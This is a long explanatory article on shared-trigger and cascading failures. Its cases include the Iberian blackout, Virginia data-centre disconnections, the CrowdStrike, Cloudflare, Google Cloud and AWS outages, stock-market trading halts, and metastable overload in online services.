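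Automatic load shedding started in both countries between 12:33:19 and 12:33:22. It counters falling frequency, and the frequency was falling because generators had disconnected. But high voltage was disconnecting the generators, and load shedding could not lower it, because cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power.

### Settings that differed

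The Iberian case is not a pure example of identical settings, because many protection settings diverged from the requirements. Some plants disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which the rules allowed it.

Even full compliance with the rules would have left little margin. According to Power Magazine, Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts in transient conditions, while the usual European limit was 420. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so some could lawfully disconnect at a voltage the grid was allowed to reach.

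Varied settings did not stop the cascade in Spain, although Germany had varied its settings on purpose to make its grid safer. In Spain, each plant that switched off moved the voltage towards the next threshold, whereas in Germany an inverter that switched off moved the frequency away from it. When each shutdown brings the next one closer, varied settings help only if the thresholds are far enough apart, as with the air conditioners in the walled courtyard. The Spanish plants with low settings may have made matters worse by switching off first, which raised the voltage at plants with correct settings.

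It is uncertain how much of the cascade came from wrong settings, because several plant owners told the panel they had no fault records. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, asked in its own report for a review of overvoltage settings to prevent "incorrect" disconnections, which puts the emphasis on the generators. The panel also pointed to the operator's own shunt reactors. Operators had to disconnect some of them when voltage fell during the swings around noon, and not all were back in service when the voltage began to climb.

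Reviewing protection settings alone would leave the feedback in place. The panel's recommendations reflect this mixture of causes and include replacing fixed power factors with active voltage control, limiting the voltage to between 380 and 420 kilovolts across Europe, and requiring generators to ride through higher voltages.

### Restarting the peninsula

Restarting a dead grid is slow because most power stations need electricity to start. Operators begin with the few that can start unaided, use each to energise a small island of lines and customers, and then join the islands together. They have to match generation and demand at every step and keep the voltage down on lines that at first carry hardly any load.

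Power Peak Digest reports that certain lines in Iberia tripped repeatedly during the restoration, in addition to the failed first attempts to start stations. The Portuguese transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next morning and the Spanish grid at 04:00. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the remedies include compulsory tests, every three years or after a significant change to voltage controls or protection, for stations that can start without outside power.

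### Virginia's data centres

The systems that left the grid in Virginia in July 2024 and July 2026 were electricity consumers. Data centres have uninterruptible power supplies that take over within a fraction of a second when the grid's voltage dips. Many use batteries and return the load to the grid once the voltage recovers. Others use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and typically stay off the grid until someone reconnects them by hand.

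The event of 10 July 2024 began when a lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from surges, failed. The line's controls then tried to restore service three times from each end. The fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another voltage dip, except that the first attempts from the two ends coincided and caused a single dip. Including the initial fault, there were six dips in 82 seconds. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* records that the voltage fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal, for no more than 66 milliseconds at a time.

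Most of the 1,500 MW of lost load left the grid only at the third dip, when the data centres' counting rule took effect. If the line's controls had waited just over a minute before trying again, the counters would probably have reset. The utility's reconnection rule and the data centres' counting rule were both ordinary, but together they kept most of the load off the grid for hours.

The buildings had several power supply designs. In *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation, Bauer (2025) counted about 60 places, at 25 to 30 substations, where load dropped by 2 to 85 MW. The buildings followed the same industry curve for the voltage dips that computers should withstand, and enough of them used the counting rule for their combined disconnection to matter.

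The demand that disconnected on 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW, was nearly 4 per cent of the total on PJM's grid. The rise in voltage caused the second wave through the same feedback loop as in Iberia, but with consumers disconnecting instead of generators. Losing consumers left PJM with a surplus of power, rather than the shortage Spain faced when it lost generators, and PJM removed the surplus within minutes by turning power stations down. It used other equipment to lower the voltage. The second wave was also much smaller than the first.

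Experts disagree about what is wrong with the data centres' protection. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, told PJM Inside Lines that they are "too sensitive" and disconnect too early. Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that in 2024 nobody had coordinated the data centres' protection with the utility's. In his view, companies copied designs from one campus to the next, so the buildings tripped together.

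In 2024, most of the load that stayed off the grid had remained connected through two deep voltage dips and disconnected at the third, which supports Savalia's explanation. The 2026 event apparently involved a single fault, so a rule that disconnects load after three dips cannot explain the loss of 2,970 MW. That loss looks more like the sensitivity Bernabeu described. PJM and Dominion called their August 2026 findings preliminary, and the published summary does not give the settings behind either wave of disconnections.

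### Rules for staying connected

Six days before the 2026 event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for data centres and similar loads. NERC must submit the first standards by 31 December 2026, but these will not include minimum requirements for riding through voltage or frequency disturbances, which PJM expects in 2027. Howland (2026) reported in August, in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, that PJM was considering its own standards. Texas's ride-through requirements took effect on 1 August 2026.

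To stay connected during a disturbance, a data centre must let it reach further into the building, and some existing equipment cannot do this without a redesign. Switching to batteries costs the owner almost nothing, whereas losing power to a rack of computers can be very expensive. Savalia thinks owners should still volunteer their real settings, because planners otherwise make worst-case assumptions. In Texas, planners who doubt a building's settings are to assume that it disconnects when the voltage stays below 75 per cent of normal for 20 milliseconds, and does not reconnect during the simulation. Under that assumption, all the load that disconnected at the third dip of July 2024 would have disconnected at the first.

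NERC also wants agreements on how fast large loads may return, since a gigawatt that reconnects all at once is itself a shock.

If a ride-through rule sets a minimum and owners see no benefit in exceeding it, many may choose settings just beyond that minimum. Fewer data centres would then disconnect after an ordinary fault, but a rarer, deeper disturbance could disconnect a larger group at once.

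## Operators' reports on the CrowdStrike outage and other shared-software faults

Data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid together because a fault outside them lowered the voltage they all depended on. On 19 July 2024, a faulty file from CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers running its security software, without any outside disturbance. The file was purely a common trigger, since no crash caused another. Most of what outsiders know about the fault comes from CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

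### Twenty-one fields, twenty values

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor monitors a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. According to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), security companies use the kernel because their programs can monitor the whole system from there, may run faster, and are harder for an attacker to switch off. But kernel code can't fail and restart like an ordinary program. Windows closes a word processor that tries to read memory that isn't there, but the same error in kernel code stops the whole computer.

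CrowdStrike updates the sensor by releasing new versions of the program, which go through Microsoft's certification tests, and by sending out small files of detection rules between versions. These files describe suspicious behaviour and contain no program code. The certification tests use the files current at the time, so they cannot cover files written months later.

In February 2024, a new version of the sensor began to check for attacks that use named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. A definitions file defined 21 fields of event data that each rule could check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm as long as every rule accepted any value in the 21st field, because the sensor then did not need to read it.

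On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, and one of them required a specific value in the 21st field. At the next named-pipe event, the sensor looked for that value just past the end of its list of twenty, an error called an out-of-bounds read. It treated the data there as a memory address and tried to read from it. The address was invalid, so Windows halted the computer.

Several checks had missed the error. The program that validates new rules passed them because it compared them with the definitions file, which gave the wrong number of fields. The feature's 12 automated test cases, the stress test and the first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers all accepted any value in the 21st field. The checks were too alike to make up for each other's weaknesses. The backup alarm server in Ohio had a similar problem in 2003, when it received the same stalled program as the main server.

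Microsoft examined crash reports and confirmed that CrowdStrike's driver had tried to read invalid memory and that the computers had opened the file. It did not trace how the file led to the error. The evidence for that link comes from CrowdStrike itself, but it is strong because the company published the relevant memory from one crashed computer. That memory contains twenty valid addresses followed by an invalid one.

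CrowdStrike says less about the scale of the outage. In its summary, it attributes the crash to the mismatch, the out-of-bounds read and the lack of a suitable test, which explains why any one computer failed. Millions failed because the company sent the file to all its customers at once. CrowdStrike addresses this in the last of its six findings, as advice: "Each Template Instance should be deployed in a staged rollout." It also describes the scenario as "incapable of recurring", which is plausible for the 21st field, but another kind of rule could have a different flaw.

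### Less than one per cent of Windows computers

The file was live for 78 minutes. According to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, it affected only Windows computers that had the February version or a later one, were online during that time and received the file. It was just after midnight in New York, so American office computers that staff had switched off for the night were not affected, but hospitals and airlines run many of their computers around the clock.

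Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than one per cent of all Windows machines. Microsoft gave no method with the estimate. It collects only a sample of crash reports, from customers who choose to send them, so the estimate cannot have been a simple count of those reports.

Microsoft attributes the wide harm to CrowdStrike's customers being mainly large organisations that run critical services. Failures also do more damage when they are concentrated. If 1,000 computers fail across 100 hospitals and each hospital loses ten of its 1,000, staff can use another computer nearby. They can't do that if all the failures are in one hospital. At Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed and staff switched to paper records, according to Healthcare Brew's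 *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*. Those computers were only about half a per cent of Microsoft's worldwide total of crashed computers.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. The sensor starts early each time a computer is switched on, to catch malicious software that also starts early. An affected computer could therefore crash again before it downloaded a corrected file. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, note that someone had to go to each machine to repair it. Microsoft released a repair tool on Saturday 20 July, but technicians needed a working Windows computer to copy it onto a USB drive, SecurityWeek reported. If each repair took 15 minutes, repairing 45,000 computers would take 11,250 hours of work,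 or more than 22 hours for 500 technicians working without a break.

The financial cost is much less certain than the cause. Digital Health Insights puts it at $5 billion to $10 billion for the Fortune 500 and close to $2 billion for health care, but does not explain where the figures come from. Any total depends on what counts as a loss. For example, an airline that moves a passenger to the next day's flight has extra costs but may keep the fare.

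### Hospitals seen from outside

Tully and colleagues, at the University of California, San Diego, tried to measure the effect on hospitals without relying on either company. They already had a system that scanned hospitals' internet addresses for signs of ransomware attacks. It covered American hospitals that use Epic, common software for patient records.

Every three hours, the system tried to contact each hospital's public addresses and counted how many responded. It classified a hospital as disrupted if that number was at least two standard deviations from the hospital's average over the previous two weeks. Every two and a half hours, the system also contacted the interfaces through which other programs request patient records, and logged any that failed to respond.

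Right after the update, 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34 per cent) showed a disruption. The address scans alone found 460 of them, the record-interface scans alone found 206, and both methods found 93. Four researchers then tried to work out what each of the 1,098 unresponsive services was for. They judged that 239 directly concerned patients, such as fetal monitoring and access to scans, and 169 supported the running of the hospital, such as staff schedules. More than half had nothing to do with care or could not be identified.

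The study reports that 321 services, or 58.1 per cent, recovered within six hours, and that 43, or 7.8 per cent, were down for more than 48 hours. These percentages correspond to a total of 553, the same as the number of hospitals that the address scans identified, so the figures probably describe hospitals, not services.

CrowdStrike called the study "junk science" in a statement to Becker's Hospital Review (*CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*). It objected that the researchers had not checked whether the systems ran Windows or CrowdStrike's software, had not asked the hospitals, and had ignored an unrelated outage at about the same time at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

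The objections are good reasons not to treat 759 as an exact count, but they are weaker against the conclusion that many hospitals had problems. The record-interface scans found an average of 6 failures a day in the two weeks before the outage, 128 on the day and 10.5 a day afterwards. Ordinary faults cannot explain that jump, although the Azure outage might account for part of it. The study gives no before-and-after figures for the address scans, which identified more hospitals. If the number of answering addresses followed a bell curve, about 50 of the 2,232 hospitals would fall at least two standard deviations below average in any one scan by chance, and more would do so over a whole day.

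The method could also miss real failures, because computers on a hospital ward do not usually answer scans from the public internet. The researchers acknowledged that cloud-hosted services and services behind firewalls were harder to measure, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. CrowdStrike can see which of its sensors are connected, so it is better placed than the researchers to count the affected hospitals, but its statement gave no number. The study did not measure harm to patients.

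### Switches that crashed their neighbours

A shared flaw can also produce a cascade. On 15 January 1990, about half the calls on AT&T's long-distance network failed for nine hours. The network's 114 large switches all ran the same software, which AT&T had updated a month earlier.

When a switch detected a fault in its equipment, it signalled its neighbours to stop sending calls, reset itself within seconds and resumed handling calls. Its neighbours treated its next message as a sign that it had recovered, and updated their records. If a second message arrived within about a hundredth of a second, while a neighbour was still updating, an error in the new software corrupted the neighbour's data. The neighbour then reset too, and its recovery could crash other switches.

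A minor fault at a switch in New York set off the sequence. The failures spread by feedback, since most of the switches that failed later would have kept working if the earlier ones had not reset. Suppose a switch has 50 neighbours and a 4 per cent chance of crashing each. It brings down two on average, so the branching ratio λ is 2 and the resets multiply. Lower traffic makes two messages less likely to arrive close enough together to cause a crash. If the chance falls to 1 per cent, λ is 0.5 and the resets die out, although every switch still has the flaw. AT&T's engineers stabilised the network by reducing the number of messages between switches, before they had corrected the software.

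### A file that changed every five minutes

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network of servers that passes traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. For about three hours on 18 November 2025, it returned error pages for much of that traffic. Cloudflare (2025) published an account the same day.

Cloudflare's servers score each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring program uses a file that lists the features to consider, such as traits of the request. A database query rebuilds the file every few minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every server. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database. The query then began to return duplicate entries, because it did not specify which part of the database to search. The duplicates made the file longer than the 200 features the scoring program had room for, so the program failed, and so did the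 software that handles web traffic.

Cloudflare's bad file was a shared trigger, as in the CrowdStrike outage, but an automatic process had produced it after a change elsewhere, without anyone writing or approving it. Recovery was also much easier because Cloudflare could reach its servers remotely. Engineers stopped the bad file at 14:24 and had most traffic flowing by 14:30, although a backlog of logins then temporarily overloaded the customer dashboard. CrowdStrike withdrew its file sooner, but some of its customers needed days to recover.

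Cloudflare's engineers had introduced the permissions change gradually, but the file it affected still went to the whole network within minutes. While the change had reached only part of the database, each new file could be good or bad, so the network kept failing and recovering, which made the fault harder to diagnose. The engineers suspected an attack, especially since Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, happened to go down too.

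Cloudflare was also moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one. The new version returned errors, while the old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots could have turned away real visitors. Running two versions reduced the harm, although both depended on the same file.

Cloudflare was frank about its wrong diagnosis, but its figures are not quite consistent. The file normally listed about 60 features, and Cloudflare says it doubled in size. That would make about 120 features, well below the limit of 200, so the published explanation is either incomplete or loosely worded. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services, reports errors from about 11:30 in its *Cloudflare Outage Analysis November 18 2025* (2025). Its measurements support Cloudflare's timing and show that servers were failing rather than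 network connections, but it cites Cloudflare's own review for the root cause.

### What a staged release can limit

A *staged release* sends an update to a few machines first and to the rest only if those stay healthy. Let *N* be the number of machines due to receive the update and *f* the fraction that receive it first. After each waiting period the number grows by a factor of *g*. If *k* waiting periods pass before someone notices a fault and stops the release, then

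machines exposed = *N* × *f* × *g*ᵏ,

up to a maximum of *N*. The table uses Microsoft's 8.5 million machines and a tenfold expansion at each stage. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its file, and 20 minutes stands for a faster response.

| First stage | Wait before each expansion | Exposed if stopped after 20 minutes | Exposed if stopped after 78 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | None | 8.5 million | 8.5 million |
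| 1% | 15 minutes | 850,000 | 8.5 million |
| 1% | 1 hour | 85,000 | 850,000 |
| 1% | 1 day | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 hour | 8,500 | 85,000 |

Releasing an update to a small group first offers little protection if the release then expands faster than people can detect a fault. The small group may also slow detection, because fewer customers call to complain. The company needs to watch for machines that stop reporting as well as for error messages, because a crashed computer may be unable to send one.

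A staged release also helps only if the fault appears during the wait between stages. CrowdStrike's fault probably would have appeared, because Windows programs use named pipes all the time. The AT&T flaw went unnoticed for a month, so a release staged over a few days would probably have missed it. The rule that exposed CrowdStrike's mismatch did not yet exist in February, so staging that month's version would have missed the mismatch too, and only staging the July file could have helped.

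### The case for speed

Security companies have a serious argument against delaying updates, because attackers change their methods and a customer without the latest rules may have no defence against a new attack. CrowdStrike defends regular content updates on these grounds in its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), and Cloudflare considers it critical that its bot file goes out often and fast.

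How long to delay an update depends on how often updates are faulty and how fast attacks spread. Suppose one update in 10,000 crashes every machine it reaches. Sending every update to 8.5 million machines at once causes an average of 850 crashes per update. If a one-hour first stage with 1 per cent of the machines catches all such faults, the average falls to 8.5. The delay therefore prevents about 840 crashes per update on average. It allows more break-ins than it prevents crashes only if attackers would break into more than that many of the waiting machines in that hour. A break-in can do more lasting damage than a crash, which would justify a shorter delay.

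CrowdStrike released the faulty rules to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so waiting an hour would probably have done its customers little harm. Delay could do more harm when an update blocks an attack already under way. The need for speed therefore justifies a faster route for urgent updates, but not sending every update to everyone at once.

### Changes since the outage

By August 2024, CrowdStrike had added a check on the number of fields and was distributing a fix that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It also hired two outside firms to review its code. New rules now go to test machines first and then to successively larger groups of customers, with a pause at each stage to collect data. Customers can choose when and where to install the rules. If every customer with critical systems waits for others to go first, however, the early groups may not include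 the kind of machine on which a fault would appear.

Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) describes a meeting that September at which Microsoft and security companies discussed common practices for safe releases. David Weston, who is responsible for Windows security, told SecurityWeek that such practices were the best tool for stopping outages, and that whether software runs in the kernel was "a much smaller part of the problem". Microsoft can refuse to sign a company's kernel drivers if it ignores these practices. By 2025, members of Microsoft's programme for antivirus makers committed to testing how they respond to incidents, according to CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*.

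The Cloudflare outage supports Weston's view of how faults spread, because a bad file took down a worldwide network without involving the Windows kernel. It also suggests that he underestimates the kernel's effect on recovery, since a program outside the kernel can usually restart without a technician at the machine. Microsoft has an interest in emphasising other companies' release practices over the design of Windows, and it sells security software that competes with theirs. CrowdStrike said in 2024 that Windows needed significant work before a strong security product could work without a kernel driver.

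In 2025 Microsoft added a feature called quick machine recovery to Windows 11, which lets a computer download a repair when it cannot start normally. This can save a technician from having to visit the computer, but only if the computer can still connect to a network.

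## Comparisons of trading halts and restart procedures

If thousands of crashed computers download a repair at once, they may overload the servers that supply it. Stock exchanges have a similar problem when they reopen after a halt and the delayed orders arrive together. Halts and restarts are both hard to evaluate because operators use them only when things are already going badly, so days with a trading halt will look worse than days without one even if every halt helped.

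### Halts for the market and for single shares

After the crash of 1987, the SEC and the three largest American stock exchanges agreed to halt trading across the whole market after a very large fall. The argument, according to *Critical Market Crashes*, was that a halt would give brokers time to reach their clients and get new instructions or more cash. It also points out that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict halts in 1987 and still had some of the largest losses. This comparison, like Roll's figures for that crash, is between countries that differed in many other ways.

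Before 2020, US shares fell far enough to trigger a market-wide halt on only one day, 27 October 1997, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* (2020). Trading stopped after the Dow lost 350 points, about 4.5 per cent. When trading resumed half an hour later, the index lost another 200 points in less than half an hour, which closed the market for the day. Regulators then raised the first threshold to 10 per cent, so the flash crash of May 2010, when the Dow fell by 9.2 per cent, did not trigger a halt, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020). After that crash, regulators lowered the threshold, replaced the Dow with the S&P 500, and introduced halts for single shares. *Fragmentation and inefficiencies in US equity markets* (2019) describes the resulting rules.

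| What stops | Trigger | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| The whole market | S&P 500 down 7% | 15 minutes |
| The whole market | S&P 500 down 13% | 15 minutes |
| The whole market | S&P 500 down 20% | Rest of the day |
| One share | Price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band of 5, 10 or 20% around its recent level | 5 minutes |

### Separate halts on 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, American shares opened sharply lower after heavy losses in China. The S&P 500 fell by about 5 per cent, too little for a market-wide halt, but exchanges halted trading in individual securities almost 1,300 times that day. Most of these halts affected exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade on an exchange themselves.

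Arbitrageurs normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its basket, as they do with index futures. Suppose an ETF costs $95 and its basket is worth $100 at the last traded prices, but shares making up a fifth of that value are not trading. If those shares reopen 30 per cent lower, the basket is worth $94, and an arbitrageur who bought the fund loses $1 instead of gaining $5. Many arbitrageurs held back that morning, and some funds lost about a third of their price while the shares they owned lost far less.

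Each halt removed a price that traders elsewhere needed, much as the market lost another buyer each time a firm's program paused in May 2010. It is uncertain how much of the harm came from the halts, because many shares in New York opened late for other reasons, which also left ETFs without reliable prices.

### The magnet effect

China introduced market-wide trading halts on 4 January 2016. A 5 per cent fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. According to MIT Sloan, falling prices triggered the 15-minute halt on two of the first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished the rule. On both days prices reached the 7 per cent limit within minutes of reopening. On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after opening.

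Many critics blamed the *magnet effect*, in which traders sell sooner because a halt is near. As an invented example, suppose an investor has to sell $1 million of shares today to repay a loan. Selling in a hurry costs an extra $3,000, and getting stuck in a halt would cost $50,000 in penalties. If the chance of a halt in the next hour is 2 per cent, waiting costs $1,000 on average, so the investor waits. If prices then fall and the chance rises to 20 per cent, waiting costs $10,000 on average, so the investor sells at once. Others make the same calculation, and their sales bring the halt closer. In the branching ratio λ, the halt rule raises ρ̃, the amount of selling that a further fall sets off, just before prices reach the trigger.

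In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) model trading before a halt. Optimistic investors borrow to hold more shares than pessimists do. They can cut their holdings as prices fall while the market is open, but not during a halt. Holding shares with borrowed money through a halt is too risky, so they sell before it begins. The pessimists have to buy these shares, and they pay less for them. As prices near the level that triggers the halt, volatility rises steeply, trading surges and sharp drops become more likely than sharp rises. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) found that the halt also tends to lower share prices and makes the market more likely to reach the trigger.

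*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* reaches a similar result with a different model and suggests tying halts to volatility instead of price, which would weaken the effect.

Other theorists see more use in halts. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare some price spirals to bank runs, in which people rush to withdraw because they expect others to. Halts are the usual tool against such runs, but Bongaerts et al. consider them poorly understood. A review by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy concludes that in most models any halt is harmful, because prices cannot reflect new information while trading is closed, although in a few models price limits can benefit society.

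### Four halts in March 2020

The current American rules had their first real test during the pandemic. The S&P 500 fell by 7 per cent on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The index never reached the 13 per cent trigger, though it closed 12 per cent down on 16 March.

Chen and his co-authors tested their theory on trading in the E-mini from 2013 to 2020. They measured how far the market was from the next halt at each moment, so they could use days without a halt. The results support the predicted rise in volatility and trading near a halt. However, when a market is close to its trigger, very bad news has usually just arrived, which would make prices volatile under any rule. It is difficult to separate the effect of the news from the effect of the approaching halt.

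The Golub Center's review also reports that prices fell faster as they approached the trigger in March 2020, though it cites the New York Stock Exchange as saying that the market steadied near the 7 per cent trigger on three of the four days. The WFE, the trade association of the world's exchanges, published evidence against a magnet effect that month, but exchanges run the halts and so have an interest in the answer. The SEC also asked the exchanges to study the events. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) explains that they formed a group with advisers from firms such as the asset manager BlackRock.

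The timing of the halts limits what either side can claim. Three of the four came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, and the fourth, on 18 March, came at about one o'clock. Before the three early halts, investors had little time to watch the market approach the trigger, so a magnet effect during the trading day can explain only a small part of those falls.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile just after the halts ended, and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading volume increased, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen most, which suggests that some of them had used the time to look for bargains. The study compares changes around the halts with changes in a group that the halts did not affect, which is hard to find when every American share stops trading at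 once.

The distance to the next trigger could reconcile the Chinese and American experiences. After a first halt, a further fall of 2 percentage points would close the Shanghai market for the day, while in New York a further fall of 6 points would trigger another 15-minute pause. On this view, the danger comes mainly from the prospect of an imminent long closure. But the two markets also had different investors and different news, so the comparison cannot establish that China's rule would have worked with wider gaps between triggers.

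### A service that cannot restart itself

An exchange can reopen by accepting orders again, but an online service may stay down after engineers have repaired the original fault, because its own recovery traffic overloads it. Nathan Bronson and colleagues called this a *metastable failure* in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), using examples from Facebook. Overload can also sustain itself by slowing the computers down, for instance when a long queue fills their memory and they spend more time freeing space.

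Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. If a program gets no answer within five seconds, it resends its request, up to two times. A fault then halves the service's capacity for 30 seconds. In that time 24,000 new requests arrive and the service handles 15,000, so at least 9,000 are waiting when the fault ends.

Without retries, the service would clear those 9,000 requests in 45 seconds, because it can handle 200 more a second than arrive. But a request at the back of the queue now waits at least nine seconds, and its sender gives up after five. The service is then answering requests whose senders have stopped waiting, and each sender tries twice more, so the 800 new requests a second become 2,400 attempts.

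| Stage | New requests a second | Attempts a second | Capacity | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 800 | 800 | 1,000 | Empty |
| End of the fault | 800 | 2,400 | 500 | Growing |
| Fault repaired | 800 | 2,400 | 1,000 | Growing by 1,400 a second |
| Operator turns most requests away | 300 | 900 at most | 1,000 | Shrinking by at least 100 a second |
| Queue cleared, everyone readmitted | 800 | 800 | 1,000 | Empty |

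After ten minutes of such overload, the queue would hold about 840,000 requests, and clearing it at 100 a second would take more than two hours. Operators therefore often restart machines to empty their queues, but here they would also have to reduce the load. Otherwise, in the first five seconds after a restart, 12,000 attempts would arrive and the service could handle only 5,000, so waiting times would soon exceed five seconds again.

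The service is sure to recover unaided only if its load is no higher than its capacity divided by the largest factor by which its work can multiply. Here that limit is 1,000/3, or about 333 requests a second. If overload also halved the service's capacity, the limit would drop to 167. With no cap on retries, no load guarantees recovery. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) derives this rule and calls a system vulnerable when it runs above the limit. *It is OK to be Metastable* (Charapko, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a service with the same capacity and a normal load of 750 recovers only if the load falls below 500.

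Operators run vulnerable systems because it saves money. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache of recent answers handles nine out of ten. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer.

Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, though several were only plausible cases because the reports lacked detail. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and the longest failure lasted over three days. Operators reduced the load directly in more than half the cases, but this is weaker evidence that the remedy works than it seems, because the researchers used heavy load reduction as one of the signs to identify these failures.

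They also describe a test at Twitter in which engineers deliberately raised the load on an important service on a busy day. Requests began to fail, and the success rate stopped dropping only after the engineers cut the load enough. The rate remained below target for many minutes, until the engineers restarted the service. The test is only one case, but the engineers recorded load, queues and failures throughout, while most public reports give only a summary.

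### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google rents computing to other companies through Google Cloud. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page that the booking company Ventrata kept for its customers, reproduces Google's full report on the outage of 12 June 2025. A program called Service Control checks whether each request to Google's services has permission and is within the customer's quota. In May, engineers had added a feature to it that contained a coding error. They released the feature region by region, but the faulty code ran only if a quota policy called for it, and none did until June.

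At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, someone added a policy with blank fields. The policy database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region. Up to this point, the failures had a common trigger, as they did with the CrowdStrike file. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the faulty feature everywhere within forty.

Smaller regions recovered first. In the largest ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they had to read their policies from. Full recovery in us-central1 took up to about two hours and forty minutes. Engineers limited how many copies could start at once and sent some reads to other databases.

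The regions are close to a natural experiment because they had the same software, fault and repair but restarts of different sizes. The result fits Google's explanation that the restarts overloaded the database. However, the report omits recovery times for the other regions, and large and small regions may also have differed in how busy their databases were beforehand. The report also does not establish whether the overload would have cleared by itself, so the outage may not have been metastable in the strict sense.

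### Amazon Web Services, 20 October 2025

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) is a clearer case. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to the automation that updates the internet address of DynamoDB, a database service, in northern Virginia. One program writes plans listing which machines should receive traffic. For safety, three independent copies of a second program carry out the plans.

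Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, one of the three copies was running unusually late. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but this was no longer true by the time it acted, so it replaced a newer plan with an older one. Another copy, which was deleting outdated plans, then deleted that older plan while it was in use. This left the address record empty, and none of the three copies could repair it. Each copy was doing its normal job, and the failure came from their interaction.

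Engineers restored the address by 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes after the outage began. AWS needed about another eleven and a half hours before customers could start new virtual servers normally. Servers already running stayed healthy throughout.

The delay came from a program that manages the physical machines on which virtual servers run. The program maintains an agreement with each machine by checking in every few minutes, and it stores the results in DynamoDB. During the outage these agreements expired. When the database returned, the program tried to renew them, but there were so many that renewals timed out and the program put them back in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it.

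At 4:14 engineers limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines to empty their queues. By 5:28 the program had renewed every agreement. The stall had lasted almost two hours after the original fault was gone, despite several other attempts to end it, which is strong evidence of a metastable failure. Because the engineers took both steps at about the same time, it is unclear from the record how much each contributed to the recovery.

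The recovery then overloaded other services. The program that distributes network settings to new servers had a backlog until 10:36. An automatic health check tested new servers before their settings arrived, marked them faulty and removed them, then restored them when they passed the next test. These constant changes overloaded the health check too, and it took working equipment out of service. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 by disabling the health check's ability to remove equipment.

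### Ways of spreading a restart

The simplest remedy is to make programs wait for different lengths of time before trying again. If 60,000 programs lose a connection together and each retries after exactly one second, all the attempts arrive at once, but if they retry at random moments over the next minute, about 1,000 arrive each second. German engineers gave solar inverters random thresholds for much the same reason. Google Cloud advises customers to combine random delays with exponential backoff, which means waiting longer after each failed attempt, so that retries thin out even if nobody knows how many programs are waiting.

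Google blames the June 2025 overload on the lack of random delays between retries in Service Control. The diagnosis is plausible, and Google has the best records, but it did not compare the outcome with a region that had the delays. Random delays also leave the total amount of work unchanged. A service that can handle 1,000 requests a second will fall behind if 1,200 new ones arrive each second, however the retries are spread.

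Then the operator has to refuse some requests or add capacity. Refusing requests, known as load shedding, requires deciding which users lose service. AWS delayed some background tasks to protect tasks that users were waiting for. Google added capacity on 27 February 2026, after a faulty change to a safety filter shared by all its Gemini AI models disrupted access to them. Engineers also reversed the change, and the outage ended in just under two hours, according to Google Cloud (2026).

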